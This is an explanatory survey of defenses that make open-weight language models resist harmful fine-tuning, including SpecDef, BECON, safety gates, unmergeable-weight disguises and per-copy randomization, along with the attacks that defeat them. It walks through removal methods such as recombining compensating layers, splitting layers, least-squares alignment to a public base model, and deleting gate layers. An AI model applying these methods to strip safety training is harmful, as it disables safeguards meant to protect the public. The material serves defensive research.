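A developer who wants training to collapse needs much larger factors. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) introduced spectral deformation, or SpecDef, which multiplies parts of a few weight matrices by thousands or millions. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues chose to prolong attacks through curvature after considering two other methods. They could have placed the model in a poor solution from which training cannot escape, but such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. They could also have moved the weights far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model already starts close to solutions for most tasks.

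Any matrix W factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect a vector and Σ stretches it along each coordinate. The stretch factors are the singular values of W. Their link to curvature is easiest to see in a chain of three single weights with output w₃·w₂·w₁·x. The slope with respect to w₁ is w₃·w₂·x, and as w₃ moves this slope changes at the rate w₂·x. A large middle weight therefore increases the curvature that its neighbors face during training. For matrices the paper proves

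largest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values from the rest of the calculation, and the cosines measure how well the stretched directions line up. If they line up badly the bound is weak, so SpecDef stretches several directions in several layers.

The procedure runs once, before release:

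1. Pick a few layers and factor each one's weight matrix into UΣVᵀ.
2. Multiply its k largest singular values by α. This turns Σ into Σ′ and gives a new matrix W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ.
3. Insert a compensating layer C = UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ directly after W′, with no other function between them.

The two matrices together do what the old one did, because

CW′ = UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹UᵀUΣ′Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ = W

With a single weight of 2 and α = 10,000, W′ is 20,000 and C is 0.0001, as in the lopsided toy model but with a larger factor. The extra layer is needed because the functions in most modern networks don't pass a scale factor through unchanged, so the existing next layer can't cancel it.

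The choice of α depends on the smallest learning rate at which updates still have an effect. For many language models that rate is around 10⁻⁶, which suggests an α of about a million. With this α, higher learning rates make training diverge and lower ones leave the model unchanged. In practice, smaller values of α were often enough. Applying the method to ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B takes less than 15 seconds.

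### What SpecDef stopped

The main test was a relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B, after an unlearning method called ELM had suppressed its WMDP-Bio knowledge. Rosati and colleagues ran the attack three times at each of five learning rates. They stopped a run when accuracy passed 60% or when perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had doubled. They counted doubled perplexity as a success for the defender because it left the attacker with a broken model.

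ELM alone lasted 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. When 25 singular values in each of five layers were multiplied by 10,000, every run had collapsed by step 10, and accuracy stayed near 20%, below chance. Every earlier defense in the comparison failed at some learning rate. TAR held for 510 steps at the lowest rate but only 66 at a rate ten times higher. The filtered Deep Ignorance model did better than the other earlier defenses. Its accuracy was still below 60% after 510 steps at the second-highest rate, and at the highest it lasted 126 steps, about twice as long as TAR. This is some evidence that filtering helps against an attack that uses AdamW, a common version of Adam, without rescaling.

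A scaling factor α that is too small helps the attacker. When GPT-OSS-20B was attacked through low-rank adapters, α = 10,000 made every run collapse. With α = 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the attack took 16 steps instead of 580 and reached an average accuracy of 67%, although perplexity doubled in at least one run. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger curvature also means larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as the steps don't diverge.

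The factor that works also depends on the attack, which a developer doesn't know when choosing α. An α of 10,000 was too small to stop Llama-3.1-8B from being trained to comply with harmful requests. At the lowest learning rate, the rescaled models averaged 62% on the harmfulness measure after about 13 steps, while the untreated model took 293 steps to pass 60%. Only an α of 1,000,000 made every run collapse at every learning rate.

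Rescaling can defeat even optimizers that estimate curvature and adjust their steps to it. Rosati and colleagues tried three of them on the relearning task. Sophia collapsed at every tested learning rate with a factor of only 1,000. AdaHessian tolerated slightly more rescaling but collapsed in every run at 10,000. Muon did best: at its highest learning rate, a factor of 1,000 cut the attack from 316 steps to 140, and some runs survived 10,000, but none survived 100,000. These methods only approximate the curvature, and the approximation breaks down when the scales differ so much.

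Even with a rescaling factor of a billion, scores on the knowledge and reasoning tests changed by at most one point, as expected, since the treated model computes the same function apart from rounding. But these tests cover only the model as released and don't measure the loss to honest users who want to fine-tune it. SpecDef blocks training on any data, including their legal drafts or medical notes.

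### How an attacker undoes it

None of these attackers looked at the structure of the file. SpecDef leaves both halves of its calculation there, side by side, and anyone can multiply them:

C · W′ = W

This takes one matrix multiplication per treated layer and restores the original weights, apart from rounding error. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this. They didn't try to disguise the added layers, because they had found a more general attack that would also defeat a disguised version.

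The general attack splits a matrix with huge singular values into several with moderate ones. If W is square, then

W = (UΣ^(1/k)Uᵀ)^(k−1) · UΣ^(1/k)Vᵀ

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives UΣVᵀ, since each UᵀU cancels and the k roots of Σ combine. The attacker replaces one layer with k layers, and the largest singular value falls to its k-th root. If it was a million, using two layers reduces it to 1,000 in each, using three reduces it to 100, and using six reduces it to 10. In a network of n layers whose largest singular value is M, adding at most (k − 1)·n linear layers reduces the largest singular value of every layer to M^(1/k) or less.

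The scaling favors the attacker. A developer can easily raise α from a million to a billion, but the number of layers an attacker needs to counter it grows only with the logarithm of α, and the model grows in proportion to that number. A companion theorem shows that if the inputs are bounded and the functions between layers don't amplify signals or slopes much, only large weight matrices can produce unlimited curvature. Under these conditions, the attack applies not just to SpecDef but to any function-preserving transformation that slows training by raising curvature without limit.

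Experiments match the theory fairly well. When Rosati and colleagues treated a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one added layer was enough to restore relearning at α = 100,000, two at a million and three at a billion. They then treated every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within 10 fine-tuning steps. SpecDef itself increased the model from 360 million parameters to 876 million. Undoing it took a model about 4 times that size for α = 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. In the example with hardware figures, memory rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These figures appear beside the tenfold case but fit the sixfold case better.

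A laptop with a decent graphics card can handle 9.30 gigabytes. If the same multiples held for a 70-billion-parameter model, the attacker would need memory for hundreds of billions of parameters, which would put the attack beyond most hobbyists. Nobody has measured the multiples at that scale. They also don't apply to SpecDef as published, because the attacker can merge the added layers directly.

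### Preventing accidents

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, with no adversary, from a security regime, in which someone is trying to remove the safeguards. They recommend methods like SpecDef for the safety regime. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on customer emails has no reason to search the file for compensating layers. If training collapses, its engineers will notice at once and won't unknowingly deploy a model that has stopped refusing.

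SpecDef also prevents the training that the company wanted. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that allows that training, provided whoever does the fine-tuning agrees to use it. The method collects a layer's activations on harmful prompts with refusals, finds the directions in which they vary most, and rewrites the weight matrix in coordinates aligned with those directions. It then freezes the coordinates to which refusal is most sensitive and trains the rest.

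Rotating the weights alone would do nothing, but the choice of axes matters when chosen coordinates are frozen. After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-trained Llama-2-7B had an average unsafe-response score of 53.84 across four kinds of harmful prompting. Freezing half of the original weights reduced the score to 18.43, and freezing only 10% of the rotated weights reduced it to 14.67. Kim and colleagues' method can help careful users, but it doesn't defend against safety removal because an attacker would train all the weights.

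### Blocking only harmful training

A more selective defense would make it harder to learn from harmful data but not from other data. Rosati and colleagues suggested this as the next step after SpecDef and pursued it in their July 2026 paper, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*.

In November 2026, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, proposed a method called BECON and criticized the usual reasoning behind curvature defenses. That reasoning starts from a textbook bound on how quickly gradient descent approaches a solution. For a bowl-shaped loss with condition number κ,

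(distance after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · (starting distance)²

A large κ makes the right-hand side shrink slowly, but this is only an upper bound, so the attack may go much faster. For example, a bowl that is 100 times as steep in one direction as in the other has a κ of 100. Yet if the model starts off-center only along the steep direction, a learning rate of 0.01 takes it straight to the bottom. Nguyen and colleagues derive further bounds that also depend on the size of the gradient, and conclude that a defense needs small gradients on harmful data as well as a large condition number.

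BECON trains the model to have both a flat harmful loss and a high condition number. For each batch of harmful examples, it takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that would help an attacker most. This lowers the harmful loss by roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. Training penalizes that drop, so the model settles on a plateau where training on harmful examples changes it little. To raise the condition number, BECON splits the batch into groups and uses each group's gradient length as a low-compute proxy for curvature, pushing the smallest lengths down and the largest up. These aims partly conflict, because the plateau requires small gradients everywhere.

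The BECON abstract reports strong resistance to harmful fine-tuning and relearning, with useful training largely intact. Because BECON retrains the weights, an attacker can't divide out a single scale factor. But a flat loss has weaknesses of its own. Rosati and colleagues warned in February that it permits larger learning rates, and Adam's steps don't shrink when all gradients shrink together, because Adam divides gradients by their recent size.

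Another approach tries to block gradients. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) finds the gates in a model's feed-forward layers that learning a forbidden ability would use most, and pushes their inputs to strongly negative values. Each gate applies a function called SiLU, which is nearly flat for such inputs. At −10 its slope is about −0.0004, so almost no training signal passes through. This may hinder an attacker who only runs gradient descent, but one who edits the weights directly could overwrite the sealed gates with new values.

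The Unidirectional Safety Gate is meant to let ordinary training signals through and block harmful ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, build it from two layers that they insert after the last transformer layer. The first, a cubic layer, takes an activation h, written as a row of numbers, and computes

y = (hWhᵀ) · h

with a fixed matrix W. This multiplies h by a single number s = hWhᵀ. They choose W so that hW is close to zero for a set of harmful examples. Every term in the cubic layer's gradient contains hW or its counterpart with Wᵀ, so the gradient nearly vanishes on those examples. An inverse layer then restores the original activation:

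h = y · (yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

This works because yWyᵀ = s³, so the second factor is 1/s.

Together the two layers return exactly what they receive, so the gradient passes through the pair unchanged as long as s isn't zero. In one dimension with W = 0.001 and h = 1, the cubic layer multiplies the gradient by 0.003 and the inverse layer multiplies it by about 333, which gives a product of 1. In the experiments, a separate rule in the training code, rather than the pair of layers, blocks harmful gradients. It sets the gradient to zero whenever the ratio of the length of hW to that of h falls below a threshold.

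With that rule in place, fine-tuning did not change the protected models' attack success rate in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. For example, fine-tuning on JailbreakBench examples raised the rate of an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B from 1% to 74%, while the protected model stayed at 1%. The setup nearly guaranteed this result, because on two of the three datasets the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the defender had used to build the gate. The defender had set the threshold high enough to block all of its harmful reference examples, so training on them could not change the layers before the gate.

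The rule let through a smaller share of safe examples on BeaverTails, the hardest dataset, with 79% for Qwen3-14B and 69% for Llama. Huang and colleagues also warn that small changes in data format can defeat exact blocking, and that harmful examples that slip past gradually distort the activations the gate depends on.

In their threat model, the attacker can't delete, bypass or replace the gate. They assume that the developer can protect it, for instance by encrypting it or merging it with neighboring computations, and they describe the release as partly protected rather than fully open. In an ordinary open-weight release, nothing protects the gate. The attacker can remove both layers and the rule, and because the two layers together only return their input, the model will answer as before and train normally.

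## Can a secret change to each copy be undone?

A secret change to each copy can usually be undone. Shuffling and rescaling each copy's weights stops people from adding a weight change made on one copy to another. But anyone with a closely related model can work out the secret transformation by comparing the two files, without any training data. Most of the evidence concerns the theft of fine-tuned skills, and the designers of the defenses below did not test them against safety removal.

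### Borrowed weight changes

Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one by doing arithmetic on their weights. In the simplest version, task arithmetic, each model contributes its task vector τ, measured from the pretrained model they all started from:

θ_merged = θ_pre + λ · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The number λ scales the changes. Merging needs no training, and *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reports nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face.

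This works for models fine-tuned from a common starting point because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. The models usually stay in the same basin, a region of weights where the loss is low, and so do the points on a straight line between them. A function-preserving transformation moves one model to a distant basin where it works just as well, but the points between it and the other model no longer work.

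People can also use weight differences to remove a safeguard. Someone who has unlocked a model can subtract the released weights from the unlocked ones and publish the difference, which anyone with the same release can add to their copy. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) reports that public repositories already distribute thousands of adapters this way, and that third-party ones routinely lack refusal behavior. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) showed that a small set of weights can also hold an image generator's safeguard itself. Reversing the sign of an adapter trained to suppress nudity made the model produce explicit images from an innocuous prompt.

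If each recipient got a differently transformed copy of the model, a weight change that removes safety training would work only on the copy it was made for, until someone adapted it to the way another copy's weights are arranged.

### Making a model unmergeable

PaRaMS, Wei and colleagues' defense, shuffles the hidden units of the feed-forward layers and rescales the attention heads. It chooses the order of the units that moves the weights as far as possible from the pretrained ones. In attention, it multiplies each query coordinate by a random factor and divides the matching key coordinate by the same factor, then does the same for values and outputs. When they merged a model that reads house numbers with six others, accuracy on house numbers was 84.13% without protection and 7.12% with it. Merging a protected Llama 2 model reduced its accuracy at classifying emotions from 97.6% to 21.4%.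 When the merge involved only low-rank adapters, PaRaMS could use only the rescaling, and accuracy after merging was 52.7%.

In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) went further with MergeLock, which applies random invertible matrices to each attention head and leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. These matrices, M and N in the catalogue of symmetries, combine random mixing, reordering and rescaling. In a model fine-tuned to recognize scenes, the query and key weights were an average distance of 0.3 from the pretrained ones. PaRaMS increased this to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3. When the scene model was merged with each of seven other models in turn, it averaged 78.1% without protection, 5.9% with PaRaMS and 3.8% with MergeLock. The developer can also give authorized users the matrices as a key for restoring the original weights.

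MergeBarrier, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Merge My Model!*, rotates the queries and keys and rewrites the feed-forward layers. It replaces the function f between the two weight matrices with a polynomial,

f(z) ≈ c₀ + c₁(z − z₀) + c₂(z − z₀)² + …

and multiplies the coefficients into the second matrix, so that the original matrix no longer appears in the file. The approximation changes the outputs slightly. A 13-billion-parameter math model scored 57.88% on grade-school problems after the treatment, down from 58.76%. When Li and colleagues merged it with a general-purpose model by task arithmetic, its math score was 62.17% without protection and zero with it.

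The formulas behind all three schemes omit rotary position encoding and its limits on the query and key matrices, although Llama 2 uses it.

### Early signs of trouble

Wei and colleagues attacked PaRaMS themselves with an adaptive attack that searched for the reordering and scale factors bringing the protected weights closest to the pretrained ones. This raised the merged model's accuracy on house numbers from 7.12% back to 80.32%. They then set a random 10% of the weights to zero, which lowered the unmerged model's accuracy by about one percentage point and reduced the merged model's accuracy after the attack to 64.35%.

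An attacker can also avoid the disguise by distilling the protected model into a fresh copy of the pretrained one and merging that copy, which gave 82.27%. Wei and colleagues consider this impractical because distillation takes more data and computing power than merging. Distillation would work against any defense that leaves the model's answers intact.

Li and colleagues also undid PaRaMS using the public base model, and the merged models kept about 98.5% of their unprotected accuracy on average. Wang and colleagues aligned the protected scene model with its partners before merging. This defeated PaRaMS almost completely, returning accuracy to 77.8%, but accuracy under MergeLock was only 5.4%. However, the alignment they tried on MergeLock allowed only rotations, which cannot undo a matrix that also stretches.

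### Fitting the disguise to a public model

In June 2026, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, dropped that restriction. Their Anchor-Guided Attack uses the pretrained model as a public anchor, meaning a known related model against which an attacker can align disguised weights. If M is the secret matrix, the protected weights of an attention head are

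W′ = M(W_pre + τ) = MW_pre + Mτ

Guo and colleagues found that the second term was typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the first. The protected file is therefore almost exactly a transformed copy of something the attacker can download. The attacker looks for the matrix T that best turns the protected weights back into the public ones, by minimizing

‖TW′ − W_pre‖²

where the double bars measure overall size. This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line through points, and a standard formula gives the answer in one step. The attacker then uses TW′ as the recovered weights.

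An example with a single secret number shows how the fine-tuned skill survives. Suppose the public weights are (1, 2, 2), fine-tuning changed them to (1.1, 2, 1.9), and the developer multiplied everything by 50 and released (55, 100, 95). The T that best maps the released weights back to the public ones is about 0.0202, close to the true 1/50. Multiplying by it gives (1.11, 2.02, 1.92), which is much closer to the fine-tuned weights than to the public ones. Because T scales every weight by the same amount, it mostly undoes the multiplication by 50 and cannot reverse the different changes fine-tuning made to individual weights.

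Whether recovery preserves the fine-tuning depends on the shape of the matrix. Guo and colleagues prove that the recovery error is never larger than τ, but this guarantee is weak, because copying the public weights would give an error of exactly τ. If W′ were square, T could turn it into W_pre exactly, which would erase the fine-tuning. In ViT-B/32, the image model used in the main tests, a head's query matrix has 64 rows and 768 columns. If fine-tuning changed it in no particular direction, the fit would erase only about 64/768, or a twelfth, of the squared size of the change. Experiments give better evidence that the skill survives, with recovered models averaging 88.80% on their own tasks, compared with 88.81% for the originals.

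For hidden units, the attacker has to find an order, so Guo and colleagues use one-to-one matching. They compare rows by cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows pointing in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular rows and −1 for opposite ones:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Take a public layer with three hidden units whose rows are A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3) and C = (−2, 2). The developer fine-tunes the layer, shuffles it and releases the rows (−2.4, 1.8), (3, 1.6) and (1.5, 2). The similarities are:

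| Released row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.4, 1.8) | −0.57 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| (3, 1.6) | 0.99 | 0.73 | −0.29 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Matching the rows to C, A and B gives a total of about 2.9. The next best arrangement, which swaps A and B, gives about 2.5. With three rows, an attacker can check all six arrangements by hand. With thousands, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best arrangement without trying every one.

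Guo and colleagues also prove when the matching must be exactly right. If the attacker lines up the rows correctly, the remaining distance between the two files is ‖τ‖. For any wrong order, it is at least the distance between the public matrix and a reordered version of itself, minus ‖τ‖. Let δ be the smallest distance between the public matrix and any reordering of it. The correct order then wins whenever

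‖τ‖ < δ/2

In the example, the closest reordering swaps A and B and has a distance of 4, so the proof guarantees that matching succeeds if fine-tuning changes the layer by less than 2. Fine-tuning changed it by about 1.35. However, the proof measures distance while the attack uses cosine similarity, and the two are sure to agree only when the rows have equal lengths. Matching can also succeed when the change is larger than the proof allows.

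Guo and colleagues protected one model at a time, merged it with unprotected ones and tested the merged model on the protected model's task. The table gives averages over eight image tasks for ViT-B/32 and three text tasks for the language model Qwen2-7B. All the merges in the table used task arithmetic.

| Defense | ViT-B/32, protected | ViT-B/32, after the attack | Qwen2-7B, protected | Qwen2-7B, after the attack |
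|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23 (unprotected) | – | 49.10 (unprotected) | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.49 | 66.39 | 3.08 | 48.93 |
| MergeLock | 5.10 | 66.39 | 2.26 | 49.01 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32 | 60.80 | 15.80 | 47.09 |

The attackers did not know which model was protected or how. They ran the same procedure on every model without measurably harming the unprotected ones. Combining PaRaMS with MergeLock made no difference, as the attack still restored 66.39%. With all three defenses together, it restored 60.66%.

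MergeBarrier kept a small advantage because Guo and colleagues didn't try to recover its feed-forward layers. They used the public model's layers instead and lost whatever fine-tuning had changed there. Li and colleagues had argued that recovering those weights amounts to solving "learning with errors", a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. But their argument leaves out the modular arithmetic that makes the problem hard, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The attacker didn't need to solve it anyway, because most of the protection came from the attention rotations, which least squares can undo. In Li and colleagues' own tests, protecting only the feed-forward layers left merged models with 87% of their unprotected accuracy.

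### Moving away from the anchor

The attack works because τ is small, so Guo and colleagues propose making it larger. Their Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF) adds a penalty during training whenever an attention matrix's distance from its pretrained version is less than 5% of the pretrained matrix's size. The developer then disguises the attention weights with secret matrices as before.

On ViT-B/32, ARF and the disguise together reduced merged accuracy to 4.63%, and the Anchor-Guided Attack raised it only to 27.42%. On its own, the protected model averaged 88.11% accuracy, compared with 88.81% after ordinary fine-tuning. MergeGuard, an earlier defense that also changes training, did worse on both counts. It is described in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), and it spreads a skill across many weights, then subtracts part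 of the task vector. Chen and colleagues had tried two adaptive attacks on it without success, but neither aligned the model with its public base. In Guo and colleagues' test, the Anchor-Guided Attack raised MergeGuard's merged accuracy from 33.97% to 50.56%.

Even with ARF, an attacker gets about six times the accuracy that the disguised weights give without an attack. ARF also protects only attention, because hidden units can be matched by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a row, so increasing that length would not stop the matching. The reported tests use the original attack, not one adapted to ARF. Distillation also remains possible, since it doesn't depend on where the weights are.

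### Two copies of one model

Guo and colleagues did not test per-copy randomization, but their algebra suggests that it is even easier to undo. A disguised fine-tuned model differs from its public anchor by a small task vector, but no task vector separates two disguised copies of the same model, so each should be a perfect anchor for the other.

Suppose that copy A has the attention weights W_A = M_A·W and copy B has W_B = M_B·W. Then T = M_B·M_A⁻¹ satisfies

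T·W_A = W_B

exactly, apart from rounding. Least squares finds this T from the two files, and nobody needs to know M_A, M_B or the original W. If someone unlocks copy A by adding a change D to these weights, the equivalent change for copy B is T·D.

Hidden units are even simpler to match. In the three-row example, the correct pairs would have a similarity of exactly 1, and the condition ‖τ‖ < δ/2 would hold as long as no two rows were identical. An attacker facing a pure shuffle doesn't need the Hungarian algorithm, because every row of copy A appears unchanged somewhere in copy B. The attacker can line up the rows by sorting both lists by their first number and breaking ties with the second. An ordinary computer can do this in a moment, however long the key is.

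If the developer has also rotated the residual stream, the attacker would undo that first. The table that turns tokens into vectors makes this easy, because both copies must use the same token numbering to read the same text. Each of Llama 3.1's more than 128,000 tokens gives a known pair of vectors, one from each copy, and this is far more than enough to fit a rotation of 4,096 coordinates. The same rotation converts a refusal direction published for copy A into the one for copy B.

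The recipient of copy B needs copy A's original weights as well as the unlocking change, but people who share the change could easily share the weights too.

Random damage to each copy doesn't prevent the alignment either. Against the variant of PaRaMS that sets some weights to zero, the Anchor-Guided Attack still reached 64.98% on ViT-B/32, barely below the 66.39% it reached without that variant. An attacker with several copies could also repair the damage. If each copy independently loses 10% of its weights, two aligned copies together still contain 99% of them. ARF wouldn't help if the developer trained one model with it and then shuffled that model for each recipient, because the copies would be far from the public base but still match one another.

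Secret transformations have the same weakness when hardware protects part of the calculation. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks one such scheme by matching its weights to a public base model.

### What would make alignment fail

Alignment would fail only if the copies differed in what they learned, not just in how they arrange it. Research on moving fine-tuning from an old model to a new release shows how large that difference may need to be. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) used two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They fine-tuned the first on several tasks and tried to transfer each task vector to the second without further training.

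The second model's accuracy on house numbers started at 45.97% and fell to 23.97% when the task vector was added directly. The alignment method first matches attention heads by properties that don't depend on the order of rows and columns, then matches units within each head. Adding the vector after alignment raised accuracy from the original 45.97% to 49.61%, while the original fine-tuned model scored above 95%. Alignment prevented the damage but transferred very little of the skill. No reordering would have made the two models equal, because they had learned different things in pretraining.

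Even so, an attacker with some data could do better. When ten labeled examples per class were used to adjust the strength of the change in each layer, the aligned task vector raised accuracy to 56.49%, while the unaligned one left it at 29.99%. Better methods may follow, since *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) both address transfer between separately pretrained models, and the second allows the models to have different widths. Li and Shen also succeeded in merging independently trained language models, so separate training may not be enough to prevent transfer. All these results concern useful skills, and a change that removes refusal might be easier or harder to transfer.

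Pretraining a separate model for every recipient would cost far too much. Fine-tuning each copy separately from one base is affordable, but ordinary fine-tuning leaves the weights so close to the base that the Anchor-Guided Attack can align them. A developer could push the copies further apart by running ARF separately for each recipient, but this would require one training run per copy, and each recipient could still fine-tune or ablate their own copy.

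## Does giving every user a different copy help?

Giving every user a different copy can protect users from one another, but it can't stop people from removing the safeguards on their own copy. Security engineers developed the idea to defend against attackers who break into other people's computers. But someone removing a model's safeguards can work on their own computer, with a copy they downloaded with permission, and needs to succeed only once.

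Shuffled and rescaled copies all give identical answers, and an attacker can convert one into another by lining up their weights. Conversion is harder when the copies behave differently, so that is when giving every user a different copy is most likely to help.

### From worms to moving targets

The Slammer worm infected 75,000 database servers by running the same code on every machine. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*, use it as an example of a lack of diversity. Many attacks of this period relied on a program keeping its contents at the same memory addresses on every computer. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places those contents at random addresses when the program starts, so an attack that jumps to a fixed address will probably crash the program instead of taking it over.

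Moving-target defense means varying a system, over time or between machines, so that an attack prepared on one version fails on another. A server could go further than ASLR by choosing a new memory layout after every failed attack. Compared with keeping one random layout, this at most doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs to find the right one.

Suppose there are N possible layouts. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the expected number of guesses is

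(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

If the server picks a new layout after every failure, crossing off guesses is useless. Each guess fails with probability 1 − 1/N and leaves the attacker back at the start, so the expected number T satisfies

T = 1 + (1 − 1/N) · T

which gives T = N. The ratio of the two results is 2N/(N + 1), which is always less than 2. Guessing a hidden die roll takes 3.5 tries on average if the die stays put and 6 if someone rolls it again after every wrong guess.

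Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) derived this result in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* and also attacked an Apache web server running on 32-bit Linux. They had added a flaw to Apache similar to a known one in an Oracle module. ASLR placed the relevant part of memory at random in one of 65,536 positions (16 bits). A wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, so the attacker could work out where everything else was. Over ten trials, the attack took 29 to 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

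Brad, a poster on the Dailydave security mailing list, objected that this speed depended on Apache accepting 150 connections at once and that other server programs would behave differently. His objection is fair for the 216 seconds but not for the factor of two. Shacham and colleagues also expected 64-bit machines to offer at least 40 random bits. At the speed of their attack, guessing 40 bits would take more than a century on average, so adding random bits helped far more than changing them often.

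*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) extended the analysis to attackers who do more than guess. It treats the defense as a secret key that selects one version of a program. Every version handles ordinary inputs the same way, but an attack works only if it suits the key. The table's first three columns summarize its findings, and the last gives the nearest equivalent for a downloaded model.

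| Attack | How it beats the randomization | What changing the key adds | Equivalent for a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a flaw that the key doesn't affect | Nothing | Prefilling |
| Deputy | Gets the program to apply the secret transformation for the attacker | Nothing | Fine-tuning, since the copy computes gradients that fit its own weights |
| Brute force | Tries keys, or finds attacks that suit many keys at once | At most doubles the time | Rarely necessary |
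| Probing | Sends inputs that make the program reveal its key | Some protection, if the key changes very often | Reading the file |
| Incremental | Learns the key piece by piece | Possibly a lot | Aligning the weights layer by layer |

Changing the key helps most against incremental attacks because it makes the attacker start again. An attacker who can guess a four-byte key one byte at a time needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, compared with about 4.3 billion to guess the whole key at once. If the key changes after every fourth try, the attacker must guess all four bytes correctly in a row, so guessing one byte at a time no longer helps. But when Evans and colleagues modelled a key that changed only every 50 or 100 tries, the attacker's chance of success soon passed 90%.

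A developer can't change the key of a model that people have already downloaded, so a public release loses the benefits in the last two rows.

Few moving-target defenses have been widely adopted, even where the defender controls the system. *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection* reports only a handful after more than ten years of research, most notably ASLR, and suggests that the others break things users and administrators depend on.

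### Selling each buyer a different model

Researchers later applied the idea to image classifiers. A small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and the altered picture, called an adversarial example, often fools other classifiers too. The following experiments tested this kind of attack, not model theft or safeguard removal. They are now mainly of historical interest, but they measured how much difference between copies is enough to stop an attack on one from working on another.

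*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that sells a classifier for self-driving cars. A malicious buyer experiments on their own car until they find an altered road sign that the classifier misreads, then puts the sign where another buyer will drive past. If both cars run the same model, the other car will misread the sign too.

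The obvious remedy is to train a separate model for each buyer, which took about 3,800 seconds per copy on their hardware. Zhang and colleagues also tried a cheaper method. They took one trained model M and added a small component Rᵢ with a different secret for each buyer i:

Mᵢ(x) = (M(x) + Rᵢ(x)) / ‖M(x) + Rᵢ(x)‖₁

Here x is the picture, and the division makes the scores add up to one. The added component puts steep bumps and holes in the otherwise smooth scores. Searches for adversarial examples follow the slope of the scores, so they tend to end in the nearest hole. The holes are in different places in each copy. The component takes up only 2 kilobytes per copy. It reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and from 95.8% to 95.3% on German traffic signs.

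The table shows how often an adversarial example that worked on one copy also worked on another, for three ways of searching.

| Search method | Photos, separate training | Photos, added component | Signs, separate training | Signs, added component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 5.5% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Hop Skip Jump | 5.8% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| GeoDA | 27.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

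With identical copies, every figure would be 100%. The component beat separate training in five of the six comparisons, with almost no drawback. It did much less to protect the attacker's own copy, where the Hop Skip Jump attack still succeeded on 97.5% of photographs and 96.4% of signs.

The design also assumes that buyers can't read their model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping the model on a server or inside secure hardware. In an open release, an attacker could find the extra component in the file and delete it. This would leave M, which all copies share, and an adversarial example for M has a good chance of working on many of them.

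### Attackers with several copies

A buyer can also sign up under several names, or several buyers can work together. If they average the outputs of their copies, the differences between the copies partly cancel, and the result is closer to the output of the original model they all share.

Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, found that the success rate of such an attack rose linearly with the number of copies, and they expected it to reach 100% eventually. Their improved version varies the strength of the added component, making it strong where the original model is either very sure or very unsure of its answer and weak in between, so that the target of the attacker's search keeps changing. With this change, the success rate levelled off at about 15%, even when the attackers combined forty copies. They could run a second attack with at most ten copies. Its success rate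 rose more slowly than before the change, but they couldn't tell whether it would level off.

An attacker would find it hard to buy forty copies from a company that checks its customers, but could get them from a free public download by making at most forty accounts.

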